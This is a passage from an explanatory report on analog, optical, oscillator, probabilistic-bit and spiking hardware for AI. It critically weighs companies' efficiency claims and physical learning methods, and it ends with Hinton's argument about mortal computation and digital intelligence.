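expected increase in loss ≈ ½ Σ Hᵢσᵢ²

The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, Hᵢ is the sensitivity of the loss to errors in output i, and σᵢ² is the variance of the converter's rounding error. Going from 9 to 12 bits cuts this variance 64-fold. The method gives 12-bit conversion to the most sensitive outputs and 9-bit conversion to the rest. It also reorders the outputs, because each group of 32 has to share a setting.

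The results for LLaMA-2 7B are below. Efficiency is in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), and accuracy is averaged over seven tests.

| Converters | Share at 12 bits | Efficiency in fixed-weight layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (8-bit digital) | – | 2.42 TOPS/W | 66.6% |
| Mostly 12-bit | 80% | 16.93 TOPS/W | 65.8% |
| Mostly 9-bit | about 17% | 22.82 TOPS/W | 59.9% |

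The analog design was 7.0 times as efficient as the digital one with almost the same accuracy, or 9.4 times as efficient with a large loss of accuracy. Some other models lost even more accuracy. LLaMA-3.2 3B, for example, fell from 65.0% to 52.4% with mostly 9-bit converters.

These efficiency figures come from a model of a chip, although its parts draw on measurements of real circuits. They include the energy for memory, communication and conversion in the fixed-weight layers. The digital baseline is the same machine with digital multipliers in place of the analog arrays. This comparison fairly isolates the effect of analog arithmetic, but Chen and colleagues do not present the baseline as an optimised commercial chip. Current digital chips use newer manufacturing processes, and many can work with 4-bit numbers, which would narrow the gap. Chen and Verma work for EnCharge, and Verma is its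 chief executive.

The accuracy figures assume no analog noise. In a separate test of the mostly 9-bit design, random noise equal to 0.1 of a converter step reduced accuracy from 59.9% to 58.3%, and noise equal to 0.4 of a step reduced it to 38.4%. The design therefore depends on the capacitors' low noise.

### Why attention usually stays digital

A model's trained weights stay the same from one token to the next, so a chip can write them into a crossbar once and reuse them. But in attention, the model multiplies matrices that it has just computed from the text, so the chip would have to write new conductances into the crossbar for every token.

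Flash and similar memories are too slow for that, since programming them takes roughly a thousand times as long as programming SRAM, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Even with fast memory, the energy used by each conversion would be spread over fewer multiplications. In LLaMA-2 7B, each attention score is a sum of only 128 products, compared with 512 in a full column of Chen and colleagues' arrays. The softmax step is also hard to do accurately in analog. Karfakis and Gupta therefore left attention to digital circuits, as did Chen and colleagues.

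Some researchers have tried to run attention on analog chips. In 2025, Leroux and colleagues described a design in *Nature Computational Science* that uses gain cells, which store a value as electric charge. A chip can rewrite these cells quickly, but the charge leaks away, so the design attends only to recent tokens. It also replaces softmax with a simpler function and passes results from one array to the next as pulses, without converting them to bits. Using circuit simulations, Leroux and colleagues estimated that the design would use up to 10,000 times less energy for attention than a GPU. A model adapted to the design performed about as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Nobody has shown that the method works for a modern model with a long text. Sagence has also said that it will do attention with "proprietary methods", but it hasn't explained them.

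### What the whole system saves

Speeding up one part of a program has a limited effect on the whole, and the same is true of saving energy. Suppose multiplication by fixed weights uses 70% of the energy, and analog arithmetic makes it ten times cheaper. The new total is

0.30 + 0.70 / 10 = 0.37

of the old one, so the system uses 2.7 times less energy, not ten times less. Even if the analog part used no energy at all, the saving could not exceed 1 / 0.30, or 3.3 times. Xu and colleagues make the same point about crossbars: when only a fraction of a model runs on them, digital work and conversion can still dominate the total.

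Chen and colleagues give enough detail to repeat the energy calculation for one block of LLaMA-2 7B processing a prompt of 2,048 tokens. The fixed-weight layers need 829 billion operations, which take about 343 millijoules at the digital baseline's efficiency. Attention and the other digital work use about 55 millijoules, for a total of 398 millijoules. The mostly 12-bit analog design cuts the energy for the fixed-weight layers sevenfold, to 49 millijoules, and the total for the block 3.8-fold, to 104 millijoules. Across the range of converter settings, the block's total falls by a factor of 3.7 to 4.5, assuming that the digital work uses the same amount of energy in both machines.

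Longer texts reduce the gain. When a text doubles in length, the work in the fixed-weight layers doubles, but the work in attention quadruples. At 2,048 tokens, attention accounts for about 8% of the operations in this model. At 32,768 tokens, it would account for 57%, and if attention's energy use grew in proportion, the analog design would save only about a quarter of the total. Newer models use forms of attention that need less computation, so their gains would shrink more slowly.

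The gain is smaller still when the model generates text for a single user, because the chip has to fetch every weight again for each token. Chen and colleagues assume that fetching one bit from high-bandwidth memory takes about 4 picojoules. Fetching 7 billion 8-bit weights would take about 0.22 joules per token, while the arithmetic would take only about 0.006 joules on the digital baseline. Doing that arithmetic with a seventh of the energy would hardly change the total. A phone or laptop usually can't share each fetch among many users the way a data centre does.

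A chip that held all the weights permanently in its arrays would not have to fetch them. This is the main attraction of flash, phase-change and resistive memory. Karfakis and Gupta cite projections that such chips could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100 GPU, if the model fits.

Verma argues that storing weights permanently is a mistake, because some weights are used in far more operations than others, so many cells would sit idle most of the time. A chip that reloads its arrays can keep them all busy, but it spends energy moving the weights. Sagence, which stores weights permanently, replies that its customers can keep several models on one chip. Permanent storage is probably better for a device that runs one small model all day, and reloading for a machine that runs large or frequently updated models for many users.

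### Multiplying with light

Optical chips use light instead of current. The brightness of a beam can represent an input, a filter that dims the beam can act as a weight, and a sensor that collects several beams adds them up. Two papers in *Nature* in 2025 reported working machines. Microsoft's (Kalinin and colleagues) used tiny LEDs and handled 256 weights at a time, enough for simple tasks such as classifying small images of clothing. The team projected that a larger version, which it did not build, could reach 500 TOPS/W, more than 100 times the efficiency of leading GPUs. Lightmatter's (Ahmed and colleagues) ran standard models, including the language model BERT, with nearly the accuracy of digital arithmetic. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using about 80 watts, or roughly 0.8 TOPS/W. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can reach about 1.4 TOPS/W at 16 bits. Light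 can cross a chip with little loss, but an optical processor still has to convert its inputs into light and its results back into bits.

### What companies have built and what they sell

IBM has published some of the most detailed measurements of working analog chips. In 2023, IBM Research reported on a chip with 64 phase-change arrays, each 256 by 256, or about 4.2 million weight cells in total. It correctly classified 92.81% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In the accompanying *Nature Electronics* paper, Le Gallo and colleagues reported a peak efficiency of 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W) for 8-bit inputs and outputs. Two years later, an IBM team ran ALBERT, a small transformer, on another phase-change chip. Both are research chips that IBM does not sell.

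Start-ups advertise much higher efficiency, but they have published less evidence. The table gives the companies' own figures.

| Chip | Memory | Status in late 2026 | Company's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1 | Flash | Offered for cameras and drones; evaluation kits on request | 120 TOPS/W for its technology |
| EnCharge EN100 | SRAM and capacitors | Early access; no shipping date or price | More than 200 TOPS at 8.25 W |
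| TetraMem MLX300 | Resistive | Design completed and sent for manufacture | Target of 50 to 80 TOPS/W or more |
| Mythic Vanguard | Flash, with a second digital chip | Planned for 2027 | Will run language models |

Mythic has the strongest claim to having a product on sale. Its *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* describes the technology as "available today" and validated by Honda and the US Department of Defense, and claims that a whole system delivers 100 times the performance per watt of a GPU. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the company's first attempt to bring a flash-based chip to market failed, though the exact cause is unknown.

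Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that matrix multiplication makes up 95% of the problem and that the other 5% needs an efficient digital partner. If those shares also apply to energy, cutting the energy used for matrix multiplication 100-fold would cut the total only about 17-fold. To cut the total 100-fold, the digital part would have to become 100 times as efficient too.

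This explains why Mythic bought Videantis, a German designer of digital processors, in a deal announced in May (Mythic, 2026). Videantis's technology is in the rear-view cameras of more than 30 million cars, but because it is digital, its use there isn't evidence that analog chips work at scale. According to Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up*, the Vanguard will also divide the work this way, with an analog chip for the matrix arithmetic and a digital chip for control and other work.

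EnCharge announced the EN100 in May 2025 for laptops, workstations and other equipment outside data centres. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, found no published benchmarks, sales figures or named customers, and treats the EN100 as not yet in volume production. EnCharge's specifications imply about 24 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W) for the whole card. Verma cites 150 TOPS/W for matrix multiplication alone. At that rate, these multiplications would use about 1.3 of the card's 8.25 watts, and memory, data movement and control would use most of the rest.

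The EN100 also has the memory problem described above. It can read 68 gigabytes per second from its memory. Peddie calculates that this would limit it to at most about 10 tokens per second when running a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights. A digital chip with the same memory would have the same limit.

TetraMem's chip avoids that limit by keeping the weights in its arrays, but it can't hold many. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) gives its capacity as 64 million 4-bit weights, so a model with 8 billion weights would need 125 chips. TetraMem intends it for sound, vision and small language models. An earlier version, the MLX200, has passed the company's tests of working silicon. *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026* (Turudic, 2026) describes a resistive-memory board from Weebit Nano that researchers can experiment with and that comes with sample code.

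## Could new kinds of chip lead to new kinds of AI model?

A crossbar or an optical chip changes how a machine multiplies matrices, but the model stays the same. Some experimental chips instead have parts that act on one another until the circuit reaches a useful state, and developers have to design a model around that behaviour. If such a model worked well enough, the hardware would have changed the kind of AI people build as well as its cost.

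*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for designing models around the device. Most work on unusual chips instead moves an existing neural network onto the new device, which makes little use of what the device does most efficiently. Designing around the device gives developers less freedom, as *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (Wang, 2026) explains. In software, a developer can choose almost any formula and add more layers if it proves too simple. In these circuits, physics fixes the formula, the parts mostly interact in pairs, and there is no equivalent of adding a layer.

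### Oscillators that draw pictures

An oscillator is anything that repeats a cycle, such as a metronome. Its phase is how far it has got through the cycle, expressed as an angle. Two metronomes on one table push each other slightly through the table top and may fall into step. In 1975, the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto described large groups of oscillators with a simple equation:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

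The speed of oscillator i is its own natural speed, ωᵢ, plus a push from every other oscillator j. The size of each push depends on the angle between the two oscillators and the strength of their coupling, Kᵢⱼ.

Suppose two oscillators have the same natural speed and start 90° apart. If the coupling K is 1 in both directions, the one behind speeds up and the one ahead slows down until they turn together. If K is −1, they push each other away until they are 180° apart. If their natural speeds differ by more than 2|K|, the coupling is too weak to lock them together. With thousands of oscillators, the couplings determine which patterns form, so a developer can train the system by adjusting them.

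Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) presents an image generator built on this equation. The company is a US start-up led by Naveen Rao, a former head of AI at Databricks. Un-0 starts with a large pool of oscillators at random phases. A smaller group, whose phases represent a type of image such as "volcano", influences the pool through one-way couplings. After a fixed time, the program records all the phases, and a decoder, a small conventional neural network, turns them into pixels. Different random starting phases produce different images of volcanoes.

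An ordinary diffusion model also starts from random noise, but it runs a large neural network dozens of times to remove the noise step by step. In Un-0, one continuous movement of the oscillators replaces those steps. A physical circuit could in principle make that movement on its own, but Un-0 has run only as a simulation on conventional chips.

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It uses a separate neural network to describe real and generated images, then compares the averages and spread of the two sets of descriptions. Lower scores are better. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* gives Un-0's scores on CIFAR-10, which has images 32 pixels wide, and on a 64-pixel version of ImageNet. The table compares them with the scores of two well-known diffusion models, DDPM (Ho, Jain and Abbeel,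 2020) and Improved DDPM (Nichol and Dhariwal, 2021).

| Test | Model | Learned numbers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Un-0, 1,024 oscillators | 1.3 million | 11.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Un-0, 4,096 oscillators | 19.4 million | 8.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDPM | 35.7 million | 3.17 |
| ImageNet | Un-0, 6,656 oscillators | about 44 million | 8.41 |
| ImageNet | Un-0, 16,384 oscillators | about 268 million | 6.74 |
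| ImageNet | Improved DDPM, small | 100 million | 6.92 |
| ImageNet | Improved DDPM, large | 270 million | 2.92 |

(The ImageNet sizes for Un-0 are the number of oscillators squared, which counts the couplings but not the decoder.)

Un-0 therefore needed more than twice as many parameters as a 2021 diffusion model to reach about the same quality on ImageNet. At equal size, the diffusion model's FID was less than half of Un-0's. Laboratories calculate FID in slightly different ways, and the company describes such comparisons as reference points. It also acknowledges that conventional generators still produce better images and use parameters more efficiently. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* called the results comparable to Stable Diffusion. That is an overstatement, because Stable Diffusion generates much larger images from written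 descriptions, while Un-0 generates images from a fixed list of classes.

### Better results from a simpler circuit

Two months later, Sun and colleagues improved on Un-0 with a simpler design. Un-0 has to load different couplings for each class of image, which would be slow on a physical chip and might require recalibration. Their version keeps every coupling fixed and selects the class by giving each oscillator its own pull towards a reference phase. It also drops the natural speeds and makes each coupling the same in both directions, so the system always moves towards lower energy. The choice of class changes the energy of each state. With 4,096 oscillators and 10.8 million parameters, the new design reached an FID of 5.37 on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.86 for Un-0, which has 19.4 million parameters.

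They also checked whether the oscillators contributed to the results, since a good decoder might produce passable images by itself. The full system averaged an FID of 5.41 over three training runs. With random couplings that never learned, it averaged 10.02, and with no oscillators at all, 10.14. The trained couplings therefore matter in their design. But the decoder alone did not score much worse than Un-0, which scored 8.86 with a decoder of the same size. The training methods differ, so this comparison doesn't measure the oscillators' contribution in Un-0, but it suggests that an FID near 9 is weak evidence of what oscillators can do.

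### The energy estimate and the wiring

Unconventional AI aims to run AI on about a thousandth of the energy that today's machines use. In its post, the company claims that Un-0 "validates" the greater efficiency of physical hardware, but Un-0 is a simulation on ordinary chips, so it can't show how much energy an oscillator circuit would use.

Sun and colleagues give a more detailed projection for a related model, which uses voltages instead of phases and scored 6.40. They estimate that a 4,096-node circuit would use 110.6 nanojoules per image. The model also needs a decoder, which is a conventional network. With the decoder running on an efficient in-memory chip, the total would be 5.9 microjoules per image, and the decoder would use about 98% of it. The largest circuit they simulated in detail had only 64 nodes.

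Both designs also connect every node to every other, which takes up a lot of space. Wang compares two existing chips, both 1.44 square millimetres in area and made with the same 65-nanometre process. One held 560 oscillators connected only to their neighbours, and the other held 30 that were all connected to each other. If area grows with the number of connections, 4,096 fully connected oscillators would need about 27,000 square millimetres, more than 30 times the area of the largest chip that factories normally print in one piece. A newer process would shrink the circuit, but the largest Un-0 has 16 times as many couplings as this 4,096-oscillator example.

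Wang therefore simulated a sparser network, a 56-by-56 grid in which each oscillator connects to 24 others. It would use an estimated 23 microjoules per image, compared with 7,000 to 79,000 for digital generators. Connecting every pair of oscillators would raise energy use to about 2,500 microjoules per image and would cut the smallest estimated saving from about 300-fold to less than threefold. Wang's co-author, Sara Achour, co-founded Unconventional AI.

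The sparse network generated handwritten digits with an FID of 27.6, though scores on digits aren't comparable with scores on photographs. Small physical details made a large difference. The plain Kuramoto equation scored a much worse 289, and the good result required an extra signal that pulls each oscillator towards one of two opposite phases. Wang also changed the couplings three times while each image formed and added hidden oscillators that don't correspond to any pixel. Without the coupling changes the score was 62.7, and without the hidden oscillators it was 43.0. Such additions recover some of the flexibility that fixed physics takes away, but each needs more circuitry.

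All these systems learned on conventional computers. In *Local Learning Rules for Out-of-Equilibrium Physical Generative Models*, Bösch, Roeder and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do part of the training on the device itself. The operator holds the oscillators in a given state, measures the force on each one and adjusts the nearby couplings accordingly. A simulated 12-by-12 network learned to draw the digits 0 and 1.

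Oscillator chips exist, mostly for other purposes. Wang's energy estimate draws on a chip with 1,440 oscillators that solves optimisation problems using less than half a watt. In July 2026, Leong reported in *105,000 Synced Nano-Oscillators Offer Blazing-Fast Silicon Transistor Alternative* that physicists had synchronised more than 105,000 magnetic oscillators in 45 nanoseconds. Synchronising oscillators is much easier than giving every pair its own trained coupling.

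Unconventional AI had no chip when it released Un-0. By October it had made its first test chip and nearly finished a second, according to *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* (Nellis, 2026). Rao had originally expected research to take three years and a product to take five, but said AI tools had made the work much faster. The company bought NeuReality, adding about 40 people, because it needed engineers with experience finishing products. Unconventional AI has not published energy measurements for either chip.

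### Chips that sample at random

Other companies build chips that use electrical noise. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) describes a chip that takes the parameters of a probability distribution and returns random samples from it. This suits generative AI, which also works by sampling. A language model, for example, calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random.

The basic part is a probabilistic bit, or pbit, a circuit that keeps switching between −1 and +1. Its neighbours determine how often it takes each value:

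average value of pbit i = tanh(bᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the current value of neighbour j, Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection, and bᵢ is the pbit's own bias. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If the bracket is 0, the pbit is equally likely to be −1 or +1. If it is 1, the average is 0.76, so the pbit is +1 about 88% of the time. As the pbits keep updating, some patterns appear across the chip more often than others, and training adjusts J and b so that the common patterns are useful.

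Extropic's early models generated images in a series of such sampling stages, each removing some noise. Wang ran Extropic's published code on greyscale images of handwritten digits and got an FID of 107.8, much worse than the 27.6 for the oscillators. This was a rival's test, though, and greyscale images are awkward for pbits because each pixel needs several.

In September 2026, Extropic turned to language. *Z1T* (2026) describes a family of models that keep the general layout of a transformer but replace most of its parts. A pbit's average follows the same formula as an artificial neuron with a tanh output, so the chip can compute a layer by averaging many samples. Each extra bit of precision takes four times as many samples. On the company's new chip, Z1, a pbit connects to only 16 others. A number takes four pbits, so each output can depend on only four inputs, compared with hundreds or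 thousands in an ordinary transformer. Z1T also replaces standard attention with a version that doesn't compare every pair of tokens.

Restricting the connections made the models less efficient per operation. Extropic trained Z1T models of various sizes on conventional hardware and found that their errors fell smoothly as computation increased. If that trend continued, matching the smallest GPT-2 would take about 9.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly ten times what GPT-2 needs. The largest training runs behind this estimate used about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so it relies on extrapolating by a factor of nearly 50.

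Extropic expects lower energy use per operation to more than make up for this. It estimates 0.29 microjoules per token for a small Z1T, against 40.9 for an Nvidia H100 running at 10% of its peak speed, a 139-fold saving. At full speed, the H100 would need 4.09 microjoules, and the saving would be 14-fold.

These figures leave out the final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. In this small model, that step takes more computation than all the earlier ones combined, because it multiplies 512 numbers by a matrix with 50,257 columns, one per token. At the same 10% rate, this would take the H100 about 91 microjoules, bringing its total to 132 microjoules per token. Extropic puts Z1T's total at about 136 when a conventional companion chip does the scoring, so the saving disappears. The final step would use a smaller share of the energy in a larger model, and a more efficient companion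 chip would lower Z1T's total. However, the comparison has the H100 run a dense version of Z1T in which most of the weights are zeros. A smaller dense model with the same accuracy would be a fairer comparison.

The numbers for Z1 are estimates based on experiments with similar pbits in an earlier chip, X0. Extropic has built dozens of desktop machines around X0 and sent them to early users, who can run small programs on them. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced that the Z1 design had gone to the manufacturer, with early access planned for 2027. The chip will have 269,568 pbits and use less than one watt. Holding a whole Z1T model would take many Z1 chips, and Extropic hasn't worked out how many. Normal Computing, a competitor, has designed a chip called CN101 for linear algebra and random sampling, and plans later versions for generating images and video.

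### Spiking networks

Many neuromorphic chips imitate the brief pulses, called spikes, that neurons in the brain send one another. A simple spiking neuron adds up its inputs over time, slowly leaks what it has stored, and sends a spike when the total passes a threshold. Suppose it keeps 90% of its total from one step to the next, receives 0.4 at each step and has a threshold of 1. Its total is 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.084, so it spikes at the third step and resets to zero.

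Spiking networks can save energy in two ways. A neuron that receives no spikes needs little computation, and because a spike is a 1, the chip can add the weight instead of multiplying by it. The gain depends on the hardware, because GPUs handle sparse networks poorly. Training is also harder. Backpropagation relies on calculating how a small change in a weight affects the output, but a small change usually makes no difference to whether a neuron spikes. Developers address this by using a smooth substitute for the threshold during training, or by converting a trained conventional network into a spiking one.

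SpikingBrain, described in 2025 by researchers led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is one of the largest spiking language models, with versions of 7 billion and 76 billion weights. The team started from Qwen2.5, an ordinary transformer, replaced much of its attention with forms that need less computation, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. When they coded its internal signals as spikes, about 69% of the values were zero. For a prompt of 4 million tokens, the smaller version produced its first token more than 100 times faster than the original design. That speedup came from the changes to attention rather than the spikes, and the models ran on GPUs. The saving from the spikes will remain an estimate until someone runs the model on a chip that can skip the zeros.

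Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a recurrent language model with 370 million weights, which avoids matrix multiplication, to run on Intel's Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip. In preliminary results, it generated text up to three times as fast as transformers on a small GPU, with half the energy. The saving is modest compared with the thousandfold targets, but it involves a working chip.

IBM's experience suggests that research on new kinds of chip can instead end up helping existing kinds of AI model. Its TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million spiking neurons. NorthPole, introduced in 2023, kept the research programme's most successful idea, placing memory beside each processor, but gave up spikes and runs ordinary neural networks with digital arithmetic. On a standard image-recognition model, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with similar manufacturing technology.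 A year later, IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights across 16 NorthPole cards.

### What would count as a new path

A new kind of model would need to beat conventional ones on a useful task at the same total cost, including decoders, companion chips and readout. It would also need to keep improving with scale quickly enough to avoid falling behind.

Nobody has yet shown that a model designed for a new kind of chip outperforms a conventional one given the same resources. The Loihi 2 result comes closest, but it is preliminary and the model is tiny by current standards. The oscillator and p-bit results depend on energy estimates for chips of a size that nobody has tested.

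Some evidence suggests that these models improve with scale. Un-0's FID on ImageNet fell by 20% when the number of couplings rose sixfold. By comparison, Improved DDPM's fell by 58% with 2.7 times as many weights, although its two versions also had different amounts of training. Sun and colleagues halved their FID with about 16 times as many parameters, a larger improvement than Un-0's. Extropic's curve is encouraging for small models, but it starts well behind the transformer's. SpikingBrain provides little evidence about scaling because it inherited most of its ability from Qwen.

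A good idea that had lost Hooker's hardware lottery would probably also have weak early results. Thousands of researchers have spent years improving conventional image generators, and the quick improvement on Un-0 suggests that oscillators still have easy gains left. But oscillators are in a different position from neural networks in the 1990s, because Unconventional AI has raised $475 million and researchers can use GPUs to test an oscillator model's image quality before anyone builds the chip. So far those simulations have covered only small images, and simulating much larger systems would be expensive.

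Customer demand also encourages makers of new hardware to stay close to existing models. Extropic built Z1T to resemble a transformer because transformers account for so much of the computing that customers want to buy, though it expects its chips to lead to entirely new families of models in the long run.

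## What would change if a model's weights could not be copied?

Most of the chips described so far use weights trained on a conventional computer and saved in a file. A device could instead learn by adjusting its own circuits, and what it learned might then work only on that device. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. He explored the idea as a way to save energy, and it later became part of an argument that digital AI may surpass the human mind.

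### Hinton's argument

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton starts from the separation of software and hardware, which lets the same weights compute the same thing on any suitable digital chip. This requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, but Hinton calls digital models immortal because a saved model can outlive every machine it has run on.

The separation also lets many copies of a model learn at once. Suppose two copies start out identical, with a particular weight set to 2.4. Training on different documents would raise that weight by 0.10 in one copy and lower it by 0.02 in the other. The average change is an increase of 0.04, so both copies change the weight to 2.44. When they do this for every weight, each copy benefits from documents that only the other has processed.

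A machine that learns may not need such exact hardware. An analog device could use cheap, imprecise, low-power parts and learn to work with their quirks. In Sana's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton said he spent a couple of years at Google trying to run large language models this way. He hoped to use about 30 watts, as a brain does, instead of something like a megawatt, but he never got it to work.

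Weights learned on an analog device would suit only that device. Suppose a connection is set to 2.4, but the cell that stores it passes 10% less current than it should, so the connection acts like 2.16. If the same cell in another device passes 10% too much, the same setting would act like 2.64. With billions of such differences, the second device would behave differently from the first even with the same weights, and averaging the two devices' weights would make little sense. The second device could still learn by imitating the first one's outputs, which researchers call distillation. Hinton compares this to people teaching one another through sentences, and considers it very inefficient.

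### A trillion weights against a hundred bits

In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information and that people exchange perhaps 10 bits per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) also puts the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, based on nearly a century of measurements. It illustrates this rate with the game Twenty Questions, in which a player needs only a few seconds to think of a thing, and twenty yes-or-no answers can pick it out from about a million possibilities (2²⁰).

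Digital copies of a model can share far more information than people do. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. That equals 10 billion sentences, and a person conveying 10 bits per second would need about 3,200 years to share it. If the copies made the exchange in one second, they would be 100 billion times faster than people. Hinton gives looser figures for the ratio, "billions of times" in the 2025 interview and "millions of times" in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

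These figures compare amounts of data, which are a poor measure of knowledge. Many of the trillion bits are redundant, and developers can often compress such updates heavily with little harm. A sentence is short because the listener already knows the language and much of the subject. A sentence can also reach millions of people at once.

The limit of 10 bits per second applies to people, not to analog chips. An analog chip that trained others by producing 1,000 tokens per second, each carrying 10 bits, would be a thousand times faster than a person and could pass on a trillion bits in about three years. It could go faster still by sending a probability for every possible token instead of a single choice. Digital copies would keep a large advantage, but a much smaller one than the comparison with human speech suggests.

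### Why backpropagation needs a model of the hardware

A device that learns from its own quirks also needs a suitable learning method. Backpropagation works backwards from the output, so the correction to each weight depends on all the later layers. In a chain of three multiplications, the output is

y = w₃w₂w₁x

so a small change in w₁ changes y by w₃w₂x times as much. To adjust w₁ correctly, the computer needs to know w₂ and w₃. A digital chip has their exact values, but an analog chip's components may differ from their settings. If 20 later layers were each 5% stronger than the computer assumed, it would misjudge the effect of w₁ by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7.

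Real errors partly cancel out, but they still grow quickly. In an example from *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021), a simulation differed from the real system by 0.5% after one layer and by 30% after twenty. The paper's solution is to send each input through the real device and use the simulation only for the backward calculation. This reduces the errors but still requires a digital model of the device.

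The device could instead run the backward calculation on its own analog circuits. However, *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) points out that the forward and backward calculations usually need different circuit arrangements, and that differences between components cause errors that build up from layer to layer.

The simplest method that needs no model is trial and error. In Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton describes changing one weight slightly, testing the network on a few hundred images and keeping the change if it helps. In a network with a billion weights, trying each weight once on even a hundred images would take 100 billion runs, so a practical method has to adjust many weights at once.

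### Learning with two forward passes

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, published in 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network processes a good example, such as a picture of a 7 labeled "7", and a bad one, such as the same picture labeled "3". Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the good example and weakly to the bad one.

Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025), in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, explain how the original version measures this response. A layer's "goodness", g, is the sum of the squares of its neurons' outputs. The layer compares g with a threshold, θ, to estimate the probability that the example is good:

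p = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − g))

Suppose θ is 3 and three neurons output 2, 1 and 0 for the good example, so g is 5 and p is 0.88. If they output 1, 1 and 1 for the bad example, g is 3 and p is 0.5. The layer makes a small change to raise the first probability and a larger one to lower the second, because the second is further from its target.

Because no error signal passes between layers, training doesn't require exact knowledge of what happens between them. *Backpropagation-free Training of Deep Physical Neural Networks* (2023) uses a version of the algorithm to train networks that alternate between trainable layers and physical systems, without a digital model of those systems.

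The drawback is that an early layer can't learn what later layers need from it. Gong and colleagues show that accuracy tends to fall in the deeper layers of image networks trained with the original algorithm. According to *Forward Target Propagation* (2025), the algorithm was originally limited to four hidden layers.

In a newer version of forward-forward training, Gong and colleagues dropped the bad examples and trained each layer to identify an image's category by itself. They reported the first successful use of the method on ImageNet, classifying 51.6% of images correctly. The right answer was among the network's top five guesses for 75.2% of images, compared with about 85% for AlexNet in 2012. *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) reached 71.6% on an easier version of ImageNet with 100 categories instead of 1,000, and an extra step added 1.4 percentage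 points. These networks ran on conventional computers, so the results provide little evidence of how well the algorithm would work with the flaws of real analog hardware.

### Resistors that adjust themselves

Other researchers have built circuits that learn without a processor. One kind, the contrastive local learning network, is a web of adjustable resistors. The operator applies voltages to some points as inputs and reads the voltages at others as outputs. *Physical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the current does the calculation by settling into the pattern that wastes the least power.

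To learn, the network compares a free state, in which the outputs settle naturally, with a clamped state, in which the operator holds them at or closer to the right answers. Each resistor changes its conductance, G, according to the voltage across it in the two states:

change in G = learning rate × (V²free − V²clamped)

Two resistors, each with a conductance of 1, are connected in series between 1 volt and 0 volts. The output is the voltage at the point between them, which is 0.5 volts, but the right answer is 0.6. Clamping the output at 0.6 lowers the voltage across the upper resistor from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the voltage across the lower one from 0.5 to 0.6. Each conductance then changes by an amount that depends only on the squares of the voltages across its own resistor before and after clamping. With a learning rate of 1, the upper conductance rises by 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, and the lower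 one falls by 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. When the operator releases the output, it settles at 1.09 / (1.09 + 0.89), or about 0.55 volts, halfway to the right answer.

*Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) used a working circuit with 32 of these self-adjusting elements and 16 connection points. The design modifies the learning rule to make it less sensitive to analog flaws, so learning in place does not automatically overcome them. *Unsupervised and probabilistic learning with Contrastive Local Learning Networks* (Guzman, Ciarella and Liu, 2025) trained a larger network on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, but only in simulation.

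The theory also has gaps. *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning* (2026) explains that a network of ordinary resistors can compute only linear functions, so harder tasks need components such as diodes or transistors. *Target-Clamped Contrastive Learning in Nonlinear Resistive Networks with Monotone Elements* (2026) proves that one version of the method finds the best possible settings for some nonlinear networks, but the proof covers only networks with no hidden points between inputs and outputs. The paper describes the hardware so far as small prototypes that learn toy tasks.

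A related method, equilibrium propagation, has gone much further in software. It lets the network settle, then pushes the outputs slightly towards and away from the right answer, and uses the difference to adjust the weights. *PotentialEP* (2026) reports that researchers have used it to train ImageNet classifiers. Image generators trained this way had produced nothing more complex than handwritten digits until that paper's model generated small colour photographs. Hinton's claim that backpropagation scales better than any known method for analog hardware still holds.

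### Would digital minds outgrow biological ones?

Hinton concludes that large digital systems can probably learn far more than brains can and may soon be much more intelligent than people. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that Hinton still expects this.

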